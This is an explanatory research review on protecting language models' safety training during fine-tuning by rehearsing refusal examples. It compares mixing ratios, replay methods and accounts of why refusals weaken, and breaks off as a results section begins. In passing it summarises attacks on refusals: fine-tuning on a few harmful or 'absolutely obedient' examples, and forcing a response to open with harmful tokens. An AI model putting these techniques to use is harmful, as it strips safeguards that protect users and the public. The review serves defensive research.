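# Rehearsing safety examples during fine-tuning: effects, costs and the data it needs

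## Why fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals

Rehearsal, or replay, means mixing examples of old material into a neural network's new training so that it keeps what it learned earlier. Since 2023 researchers have used it to protect the safety training of large language models. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb can become less likely to refuse after further training, even if the new data contain nothing worse than summaries or everyday instructions. Mixing in safety examples, which pair a prompt with the response the model should give (usually a harmful request with a refusal), reduces this effect. It is less clear how much it helps, what drawbacks it has and which examples to use.

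### Fine-tuning and safety alignment

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers first pre-train it on an enormous amount of text. This makes it fluent, but a pre-trained model will often help with a harmful request as readily as with a harmless one. Further training, called safety alignment, changes this. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) expect an aligned model to comply with ordinary prompts and refuse harmful ones. Developers align a model by training it to imitate good responses, or by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that human raters prefer.

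Supervised fine-tuning is the imitation method, and customers use it too, to adapt a finished model to their own task. Each training example has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions), a user message $u_i$ and a target response $a_i$. Training looks for the change in weights $\Delta\theta$ that makes the targets most probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

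Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the aligned model and $m$ for the number of examples. The sum includes harmful requests only if the data contain some. The objective does not penalize a change in the weights that raises the probability of the customer's responses but happens to lower the probability of refusals.

Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It freezes the original weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, learns two thin matrices whose product is the update. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) used a rank of 16, which for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Its models still became more likely to answer harmful requests after LoRA training on a series of harmless tasks.

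Companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the result without holding the weights. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, January 2024) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered such customization or had announced plans to. The provider controls the training procedure, so it can add its own safety examples for rehearsal, but it does not control what the customer uploads.

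### The evidence that harmless data can do this

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, an early demonstration from October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, both current models at the time, for one pass over public datasets not designed to do harm. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with responses, and LLaVA-Instruct, which they used only for Llama, contains instructions about images. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5, and the harmful compliance rate was the share of responses that scored 5.

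| Model | Task data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures for a single model differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues used both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on these datasets weakened refusals but did not eliminate them, whereas ten deliberately harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure to 88.8%. Qi and colleagues also tested an early form of the remedy by mixing 500 safety examples into Alpaca. This brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure after fine-tuning down from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above where it started.

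Newer models show the same pattern. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 3,000 random Dolly examples and measured a rise from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends a good deal on how the training is run, and Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, think researchers have overstated the effect. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, they cut the rate of harmful compliance from 15.96% to 4.62% by adjusting the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), the batch size (how many examples go into a step) and similar settings. Scores for general usefulness stayed about the same. When they replaced Dolly with 15,000 examples from another harmless instruction set, ORCA, the rate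 was 0.0%. It is unclear why ORCA did so little damage. It resembled a public safety dataset slightly more than Dolly or Alpaca did, but the similarity was tiny for all three. In experiments with aggressive training settings, rehearsal may get credit for repairing damage that gentler settings would have avoided.

### Forgetting, and where rehearsal came from

The most common explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill through training on a new one. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named it in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 single-digit addition problems involving the number one until it answered them all, then trained it on the problems involving two. After a single round of the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. In a second experiment, a network easily learned two lists of paired items when trained on both together,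 but lost the first list when trained on them in sequence. The usual account is that a network stores everything in the same weights, so new training changes weights that old answers depend on. The second experiment suggests a remedy, rehearsal, which Anthony Robins described in 1995 as retraining the network on some of the old material whenever new material arrives. For cases where the old data no longer exist, he proposed "pseudo-rehearsal", which uses artificial examples instead.

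Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, showed that rehearsal works well in language models. They started from T0, a model already trained on 50 datasets, and taught it eight new tasks one after another, including writing haiku and composing headlines that contain a given word. At each stage they replayed 1% of the data from all earlier training. At the end, the larger of their two models (11 billion weights) kept 99.8% of the score it could have reached by training on each task alone, and the smaller (3 billion) kept 98.0%. In trial runs with single tasks and no rehearsal, performance collapsed on 12 test datasets outside T0's original training. With 0.25% of the old data replayed, it hardly changed, even though none of the replayed data came from those 12 datasets. However, 1% of the old data can still be a lot compared with the new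 data. Scialom and colleagues counted 100,000 examples per dataset, so 50 old datasets would supply roughly 50,000 examples alongside at most 100,000 new ones.

Alssum and colleagues apply the idea to safety by treating alignment as the first task and the customer's data as the second. The model should learn the second task while its loss (its average error) on the safety data stays close to its level after alignment. If forgetting fully explains why refusals weaken, rehearsal should work, and the best examples to rehearse should be the alignment data or something very similar. Outsiders can rarely test this on commercial models. Henderson and colleagues found that most companies kept their safety guardrails private even when they released the model, so researchers generally rehearse refusals from public datasets and hope that these are similar enough to the original data.

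Fine-tuning may weaken refusals more by teaching the model to comply than by making it forget how to refuse. Qi and colleagues raised this possibility, since a dataset of only helpful answers works against harmlessness, and their experiments give it some support. They wrote ten examples with no harmful content, in which the model played an "absolutely obedient agent" and began its answers by affirming that it would do as asked. After ten passes over these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful compliance rose from 0% to 87.3%. If this explanation is right, rehearsal should still help, because refusals are counterexamples to "always comply". There would then be less reason to expect that the rehearsed refusals must match the original alignment data.

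### The opening words of a response

The damage done by affirmative openings is consistent with the argument by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, that alignment mostly changes how a response begins. On the same 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they forced the unaligned base model to start its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful compliance fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any training. When they forced the aligned model to start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

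A behaviour that depends on so few tokens is easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, the gradients, which set the direction and size of each weight change, were largest at the first few token positions. Six updates raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Their best evidence comes from an intervention. They altered the fine-tuning objective so as to multiply the gradient at token position $t$ by a weight

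$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)]\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)$ is the probability that the original model gave to the training token $y_t$ after the text before it, $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability that the current model gives it, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as fine-tuning makes the token more likely than it was originally. A large $\beta_t$ makes it shrink sooner. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and only 0.1 after that, so the opening of each response stayed near the original while the rest could change fairly freely. With Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum, a set of dialogue summaries, harmful compliance after fine-tuning was 3.2%, against 23.4% with the ordinary objective, and the summary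 score slipped only from 51.7 to 50.1. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, there was little harm to prevent (3.3% under ordinary fine-tuning) and accuracy dropped from 41.7% to 37.4%.

This comes closer to testing the mechanism than any evidence for the forgetting account alone, but the support from harmless data comes from only one model. Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT stayed between 2.0% and 2.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on each of the three harmless tasks, so there was hardly any weakening to explain.

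If refusal depends mostly on a response's opening words, rehearsal should need few examples, and refusals from almost any source should work as long as they keep the usual openings probable. A likely side effect is that openings like "I cannot" would spread to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Rehearsing ordinary refusals would also do little to protect a model once an attacker has forced it past its first words.

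Training can make alignment less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which the response starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal, mixed with harmless instructions. When its response was forced to begin with five harmful tokens, the model went on to comply harmfully 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% without this training. It also lost less of its safety in later fine-tuning on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the alignment data in stages had a similar effect. A measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe text at token positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models.

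### A pull back towards pre-training

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat a language model as a program that compresses several datasets at once. In their derivation, adding a small new dataset worsens the model's fit on the smaller of two old datasets faster, roughly in proportion to the ratio of their sizes. They compare this to springs in series, where the same force stretches the weak spring (the alignment data) more than the stiff one (the pre-training data). If the pre-training set is a thousand times the size of the alignment set, the new data shift the model's fit on the alignment data about a thousand times as far as its fit on the pre-training data. They call the resulting tendency to return to pre-training behaviour "elasticity".

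The experiments partly support this. Ji and colleagues found that models trained on more safe data (up to 10,000 examples) lost their safety faster when fine-tuning on unsafe data began, and that the initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training. But these experiments used unsafe data, which, unlike harmless data, work directly against alignment. The derivation also assumes a model that fits all the datasets jointly, whereas real fine-tuning happens after pre-training and leaves out the pre-training data.

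Bach and colleagues studied a case closer to harmless data. They sorted Dolly examples by the size of the gradient each produced in the aligned model, then fine-tuned on different groups. Qwen-2.5-7B ended closer to its pre-trained version, and further from its aligned version, after training on high-gradient examples than after training on mid-gradient ones. Its harmful compliance was 18.4% after the high-gradient examples and 5.8% after the mid-gradient ones. Llama-3.1-8B moved in the same directions, but even after the high-gradient examples its outputs remained much nearer to the aligned model's than to the pre-trained model's, so it is too strong to say that it returned to its pre-trained behaviour. The high-gradient examples were typically tasks such as classification, where the target answer is short and an aligned model would write a longer one. This fits the opening-words account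 about as well, since a one-word answer changes how a response begins.

If elasticity is the cause, rehearsed safety examples would work by counteracting the effect of the task data. Their quantity relative to the task data should then matter more than their exact content, and a developer would have to include them in every later round of fine-tuning. Heavier safety training beforehand would be a poor substitute, since the more thoroughly aligned models lost their alignment faster. The three accounts can all be partly true, because a model could forget its safety training by drifting towards its pre-trained state, with the drift doing most harm in the first few tokens. But they differ on how much the choice of safety examples matters. The choice matters much more if the model has to repeat its original alignment training than if it needs only examples of how refusals begin.

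### Three measurements

Experiments on rehearsal report up to three numbers. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. Many papers call it the attack success rate, or ASR, even when the test involves no attack. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. Researchers usually measure it on look-alike prompts, which resemble harmful requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Without it, the harmful compliance rate can mislead, because a model that refuses everything scores 0%. The task score measures how well the model does the task the customer fine-tuned it for, and the metric depends on the task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, for example, use the share of correct answers for science questions, textual similarity to the reference for code, and overlap with a reference summary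 for summarization.

Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so the first two numbers normally come from a judge model, a classifier that labels each response. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado use one judge for harmful content and another, WildGuard, for refusals. Judges make mistakes, and they apply different standards. The GPT-4 judge used by Qi and colleagues counts only the top score as harmful, so a response scored 4 counts as safe. Kim and colleagues also use keyword matching, which marks a response as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase. This method passes a response that apologizes and then gives the instructions, and fails one that is harmless nonsense.

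The test requests, system prompts and training settings also differ between papers. In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues measured a harmful compliance rate of 12.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat after fine-tuning on Dolly, while Kim and colleagues measured 15.96% before they adjusted the training settings. We can't tell how much of that gap comes from differences in measurement rather than in the models. Comparisons between methods within one paper, using the same requests and judge, are much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

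## Uniform rehearsal step by step, and how many examples it takes

Uniform rehearsal is the simplest way to use safety examples in fine-tuning. The developer draws them from a larger set, giving every example the same chance of selection regardless of what the model has forgotten. The method needs extra data but no new training code.

### The procedure

1. Choose a safety dataset, usually a public one.
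2. Draw $m$ examples from it at random. These form the safety buffer.
3. Add them to the $n$ task examples, in the same chat format.
4. Shuffle the combined set, so that safety examples turn up throughout training and not in one block.
5. Train on the result with the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which treats all examples alike.

The share of safety examples in the combined set is the mixing ratio, $r = m/(n+m)$. If $L_{\text{task}}$ is the average loss on the task examples and $L_{\text{safe}}$ the average loss on the buffer, the average over the combined set is $(1-r)L_{\text{task}} + rL_{\text{safe}}$. Dividing this by $1-r$ does not move its minimum, so training in effect solves

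$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{m}{n}$$

*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses this form of the objective. The second term penalizes the model for weakened refusals, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do, and its weight $\lambda$ is the number of safety examples per task example.

The loss on a response is a sum over its tokens, so a long response can carry more weight than a short one. If a typical refusal has 40 tokens and a typical solution to a mathematics problem has 120, then 250 refusals among 5,000 solutions make up 4.8% of the examples but only 1.6% of the tokens. Safety examples can either replace some of the task data or be added to it. Fang and colleagues fix the total at $N$ and take $rN$ safety examples and $(1-r)N$ task examples, so a higher ratio means less task data. Most of the experiments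 below instead add safety examples to a task set of fixed size, which makes training slightly longer.

Fang and colleagues also apply a theoretical bound on how much safety can decline during such training. One term shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$. The others depend on how much the rehearsed examples differ from the original alignment data, and more rehearsal doesn't shrink them. The bound's constants are unspecified, so developers need experiments to determine how many examples to use.

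### Mixing once, or drawing at every step

When safety examples are mixed into the task data, chance determines when the model trains on them. The developer can instead keep them in a separate buffer and draw from it at every training step, alongside a batch of task data. Alssum and colleagues adapted several continual-learning methods that do this. Drawing from the buffer at every step lets the developer choose $\lambda$ regardless of the buffer's size, because the examples in a small buffer are repeated more often.

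For two of their tasks, they used 5,000 task examples, 250 safety examples, batches of five and three passes over the data. This gives $r = 250/5{,}250$, or about 4.8%, and $\lambda = 0.05$. Mixing uses each safety example three times. Drawing one safety example with each of the 3,000 batches of task data would instead use each one 12 times on average.

After shuffling, the chance that a batch of size $B$ contains no safety example is roughly $(1-r)^B$. For batches of five this is 78%. For batches of 128, a common size in these experiments, it is 0.2%, and the average batch contains about six safety examples.

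With batches of 128, almost every update pushes the model slightly towards refusal. With batches of five, nearly four updates in five use only task data, and the rest usually include one safety example, which makes up a fifth of the batch. Safety examples have the same average weight in both cases, but the model can drift further between corrections when batches are small. How far it drifts depends on the learning rate. At a low rate, a few task-only updates hardly change the weights, so both batch sizes should give about the same result. At a high rate the timing could matter, especially near the end of training, because about 9% of runs with batches of five would finish with ten or more batches in a row without a safety example. A learning rate that falls towards zero, as in the experiments of Alssum and colleagues, limits the damage from those final batches.

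In practice, the gaps do not seem to stop plain mixing from working. Alssum and colleagues tested it with batches of five on mathematics problems, after replacing a tenth of the task data with harmful requests and harmful answers. Harmful compliance was 5.8%, compared with 76.7% without safety examples. They did not vary the batch size, so it is unclear whether larger batches would have done better. A fair test would be difficult because changing the batch size also changes the number of updates, which Kim and colleagues found affects how much safety a model loses. One pass through 5,250 examples takes 1,050 updates in batches of five but only about 41 in batches of 128.

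Drawing from the buffer at every step should make its size less important, and some evidence supports this. Alssum and colleagues tested Dark Experience Replay (DER), which trains the model to reproduce the raw output scores that the original model gave on the safety buffer (logit matching). On the same poisoned mathematics data, harmful compliance was 2.3% with a buffer of 250 examples, 2.4% with 150 and 3.5% with 50. But stored scores carry more information than the text of a refusal, which may also help explain the low figure for 50 examples.

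### The standard recipe

Most later work on mixing follows *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). Bianchi and colleagues found no open dataset suitable for teaching a model to refuse. The closest candidate was Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, but many of the model's responses were not proper refusals. So the researchers drew 2,000 of its questions at random, had GPT-3.5-turbo write new, safe responses (mostly refusals), and reviewed these by hand.

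They also had GPT-3.5-turbo turn each question into an instruction. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the reworded ones, while an even mixture of the two worked about as well as instructions alone. The released dataset is somewhat larger than the paper's description suggests. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) count 2,483 pairs, and later papers use that figure.

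Bianchi and colleagues took 20,000 examples from Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions, and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples, for mixing ratios from 0.5% to 9.1%. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA for four passes. Their hardware processed only four examples at a time, but they accumulated gradients over 128 examples before each update, so the batch size for calculations is 128.

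Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand. To compare different amounts of safety data, they trained a separate model to score the harmfulness of a response from 0 to 4. The scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. The pattern was the same when they scored responses with OpenAI's content moderation tool, and when they tested the other two models. With the most safety examples, the models also refused many harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. A weakness is that the scoring model learned from the same red-teaming data that supplied the safety questions, though Bianchi and colleagues did not expect this to matter because their test requests came from elsewhere.

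This is only loosely rehearsal, because the models were pre-trained but not aligned and so had no safety training to forget. The experiment showed that a small share of safety examples can teach a model to refuse while it learns to follow instructions. It did not test whether the same share preserves refusals in a model that already has them, though that is probably easier.

### How the effect grows with the number of examples

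Pham and colleagues used the same recipe to measure the effect of the number of safety examples more finely. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 Alpaca examples, for three passes in batches of 128, and added between 50 and 1,000 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. They mainly studied more sophisticated ways of choosing examples and used random sampling as the baseline. Because results can vary from one random sample to another, they repeated the sampling ten times for each amount.

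Pham and colleagues measured harmful compliance on SALAD-Bench, using requests that had been reworded to get past a model's refusals. A judge model labelled the responses. They also scored responses to 700 plainer harmful prompts on the 0-to-4 scale of Bianchi and colleagues. In the table, the second and third columns are calculated from the dataset and batch sizes, and the ± figures are the confidence intervals that Pham and colleagues report.

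| Safety examples | Mixing ratio | Batches with no safety example | Harmful compliance | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | about 58% | 2.37 |
| 50 | 0.2% | 73% | 50.7% ± 2.5 | 2.16 ± 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 53% | 38.7% ± 3.3 | 1.84 ± 0.09 |
| 150 | 0.7% | 38% | 27.4% ± 3.7 | 1.48 ± 0.11 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 20% | 14.4% ± 2.1 | 0.95 ± 0.09 |
| 350 | 1.7% | 11% | 10.5% ± 1.4 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |
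| 500 | 2.4% | 4% | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 0.64 ± 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.2% | 7.1% ± 0.9 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |

The returns diminish sharply after about 250 examples. Going from 150 to 250 lowers harmful compliance by 13 percentage points, while going from 500 to 1,000 lowers it by less than two. On both measures, the first 50 examples help less than the second 50 or the third 50, so a developer who tried only 50 might wrongly conclude that rehearsal does not work. The steep part of the curve is also where most batches go from having no safety example to having at least one. That could be a coincidence, since the total weight on safety rises at the same time.

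The spread between draws is widest on the steep part of the curve. If the intervals are the usual 95% ones for an average of ten runs, results from single runs with 150 examples have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so one draw could easily give 22% and another 32%. A single run is therefore a poor basis for comparing two sets of 150 examples. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is just over 1 point, partly because the draws overlap more. Two random draws of 1,000 from a pool of 2,483 share about 400 examples, while two draws of 150 share about nine.

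The table doesn't show that 250 examples are enough in general. Pham and colleagues call their model LLaMA 2 7B, without the "Chat" that marks Meta's aligned version, so their results, like those of Bianchi and colleagues, probably show how a model learns to refuse. An aligned model seems to need fewer examples. Pham and colleagues also compared Llama 3 with its aligned version, Llama 3 Instruct. Going from 50 to 100 random safety examples lowered the harmfulness score from 2.09 to 1.80 for Llama 3 and from 1.28 to 0.83 for Llama 3 Instruct. They don't report either model's score without safety examples, so we don't know how much of the gap between the models was there before any were added.

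Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on aligned models in *DataRx*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, with one safety example for every hundred task examples, or only about 70 to 100 safety examples per task. Average harmful compliance was 7.5% with examples drawn at random from Aegis, a public dataset, compared with 20.2% without safety examples. But with examples from BeaverTails, another public dataset, harmful compliance nearly tripled. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, a larger share of BeaverTails examples increased harmful compliance, and a larger share of Aegis examples sometimes did too. Fang and colleagues, who use examples that the model itself generates, likewise found that harm rose again in most cases when the mixing ratio went well above 10%. So the smooth fall in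 the table depends on a dataset that consistently shows the behaviour the developer wants.

The table also doesn't show whether the effect depends on the number of safety examples or on their share of the data. The objective suggests the share matters, because $\lambda$ is a ratio. If so, a task set of 200,000 examples would need 2,500 safety examples to match the effect of 250 here. But if a model needs only a certain number of safety examples to keep refusing, 250 might still be enough. Pham and colleagues always used 20,000 task examples, and they caution that the effect may differ for much smaller or larger sets.

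### Why so few examples can be enough

Just 250 examples among 20,000 can change a model's behaviour a lot, probably in part because the model needs to learn little from them. If refusal depends mostly on a response's opening words, as the experiments with forced openings suggest, the model only has to learn when to open with a refusal. It has probably already learned a good deal in pre-training about which requests are harmful, which would explain why a few hundred examples work on models that never had safety training.

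Recent measurements fit the idea that fine-tuning changes how a model opens its response. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of a refusal opening in five models from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. The paper's proposed defence brought it back to between 0.34 and 0.77, and the models became safer. But that defence is not rehearsal, and the fine-tuning data were harmful, so the result supports only this part of the explanation.

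The loss function also gives safety examples more influence once the model has drifted away from refusing. Suppose the model gives probability $p$ to the correct next token. The gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is $p - 1$. If the model still opens its refusal with probability 0.92, the gradient has size 0.08. If the probability has fallen to 0.05, the gradient has size 0.95, about 12 times as large. The harmless task data contain no harmful requests with harmful answers to push directly against the safety examples, so a weight of $\lambda = 0.05$ can be enough to keep the model refusing. The gradient formula is standard, but it covers a single token and does not show how far training on one refusal carries over to other requests. The DataRx experiments give this argument some support. When all the safety examples had the same refusal as their response, training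 on harmful requests that the model currently answered protected it better than training on requests it already refused.

Rehearsal can work with so few examples only if training on a refusal of one request also protects against many others. *Safety at One Shot* by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) is the best test of this. They first fine-tuned aligned models without any safety examples, then trained them for ten passes on a single refusal of a request to bypass security checks. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmful compliance rate from 1.5% to 30.9%. Training on the single refusal lowered it to 0.0% and left the summary score unchanged. The same step lowered Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's rate from 33.9% to 10.3%, slightly below its original 12.1%. Extra safety examples helped little and began to hurt performance on the task.

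They had picked that refusal with an optimization procedure rather than at random. But they also tried single refusals from 11 categories of harm, on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that complied with 95.2% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. One refusal of an illegal request cut this to 0.6%. The choice matters when there is only one example, but even the least effective refusal, about malware, cut the rate to 16.4%.

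Their explanation is that different refusals change the weights in much the same way. They computed the gradient from one safety example and split it into independent directions, ordered by size. The top 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of its strength, depending on the model. This is weak evidence on its own, because the gradient of a short example cannot have more independent directions in a weight matrix than the example has tokens. Stronger evidence is that the directions from one general refusal overlapped heavily with those from a set of 256 safety examples, with scores from 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. They then changed the weights of damaged models along only the top 20 directions, which restored safety to its earlier level. Because this experiment changed the weights directly, it supports the causal claim that a small, shared set of changes is enough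 to restore refusals.

These findings concern repair after fine-tuning, when the model is no longer training on task data. In uniform rehearsal, safety and task data compete throughout training, and *Safety at One Shot* does not test whether the same few directions explain the effect there. Pham and colleagues describe the mechanism behind their results as unverified and suggest studying how the gradients interfere. *DataRx* also leaves the question of why a few examples suffice to future research. Refusal may also involve more than one shared direction. *RefusalGuard* (2026) builds on earlier findings that refusal depends on a structure with several dimensions inside the model, and reports that fine-tuning both shifts and distorts this structure. If so, a handful of similar refusals might restore only part of it, which would be a reason to rehearse more than the minimum.

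If safety examples work mainly by keeping refusals in place, they should do less to prevent other kinds of failure, however many the developer adds. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes one such failure, in which models learned from examples that were acceptable in a research setting and then behaved badly in a setting where privacy mattered. Adding 500 to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably prevent this in any of four models, even when the safety examples outnumbered the task examples four to one. Adding more examples did not consistently work better than adding fewer.

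## Rehearsal compared with other ways to prevent forgetting, on clean and poisoned data

Continual learning has other ways to prevent forgetting besides rehearsal. Some limit how far important weights can move, and others train the new model to match the old one or merge the two after training. Several need no safety examples during fine-tuning, so they would be more convenient than rehearsal if they worked as well. Alssum and colleagues tested six methods on harmless task data. They also compared three of them with uniform rehearsal and two other defences on poisoned task data, which contain some harmful requests with harmful answers.

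### The experiment

Alssum and colleagues aligned the base version of LLaMA2-7B with 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on one of three tasks: 5,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K, 5,000 film-review sentences from SST2 to classify as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python programming exercises.

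The safety budget was 5% of the task data, so code had 500 safety examples and the other two tasks had 250. Each run used rank-8 LoRA. The harmful compliance rate is an average over three public sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, DirectHarm and HexPhi), with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge. The task score is accuracy for film reviews and the share of problems solved at the first attempt for mathematics and code.

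### Methods that store safety examples

Dark Experience Replay (DER), the logit-matching method, has a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ of harmful requests $x$, their refusals and the aligned model's logits $z$ (its raw output scores). Fine-tuning minimizes

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{B}}\,\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the current model's logits. The text of a refusal specifies only which token should come next, while the logits also record how the aligned model scored every alternative. This takes space: LLaMA2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a refusal of 100 tokens has 3.2 million logits.

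*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) introduced DER for image recognition. In one test, a network learned ten kinds of object, two at a time. With 200 stored images, it reached 61.9% accuracy with DER and 44.8% with ordinary rehearsal. With 5,120 stored images, the figures were 83.8% and 82.5%, so the stored scores helped most when the buffer was small.

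A-GEM, from Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, stores examples but does not train on them directly. At each step it computes the gradient of the task loss, $g_{\text{task}}$, and the gradient of the loss on a random batch from the buffer, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If their inner product is zero or positive, a small step that improves the task does not weaken the stored refusals, and training proceeds as usual. If it is negative, A-GEM replaces the task gradient with

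$$\tilde g = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}^\top g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

For a model with two weights, if $g_{\text{task}} = (3, -1)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (0, 2)$, the inner product is $-2$ and the formula gives $(3, 0)$. This removes the part of the update that would have damaged the refusals and keeps the rest.

Refresh Learning, from *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024), is an addition to rehearsal. In the version by Alssum and colleagues, every step trains on both task data and stored refusals, but an "unlearning" step comes first:

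$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma F^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, 2\gamma F^{-1})$$

The plus sign means the update slightly increases the loss, and the last term adds random noise. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which estimates how much each weight matters to the safety task. Because the formula divides by $F$, the weights that matter least to safety change most. The update is meant to stop the model from memorizing old examples too rigidly.

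### Methods that do without them during fine-tuning

Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) stores the aligned weights $\theta^{\text{safe}}$ and an importance estimate $F_i$ for each one. It adds a penalty for moving the important weights:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

This needs safety data once, to estimate $F_i$, but not during fine-tuning. Buzzega and colleagues suspect that such estimates become unreliable later in training because they describe the network as it was when the earlier task ended.

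Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps a copy of the aligned model and runs both models on the task data:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{task}}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{safe}}(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the last hidden state, the vector from which a model computes next-token scores. LwF works only if keeping the model's internal states stable on inputs such as mathematics problems also keeps them stable on harmful requests.

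MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it compares the change from the base model after alignment with the change after fine-tuning, and keeps the one that is larger in absolute value. It then multiplies the kept changes by a scaling factor and adds them to the base weights. For example, if alignment raised a weight by 0.03 and fine-tuning then brought it back to 0.01 above its base value, MagMax keeps the 0.03 change. But if fine-tuning took the weight to 0.05 below its base value, MagMax keeps that change and loses the one from alignment.

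### Results on harmless data

In this table and the next, "harm" is the harmful compliance rate and "score" is the task score, both in per cent.

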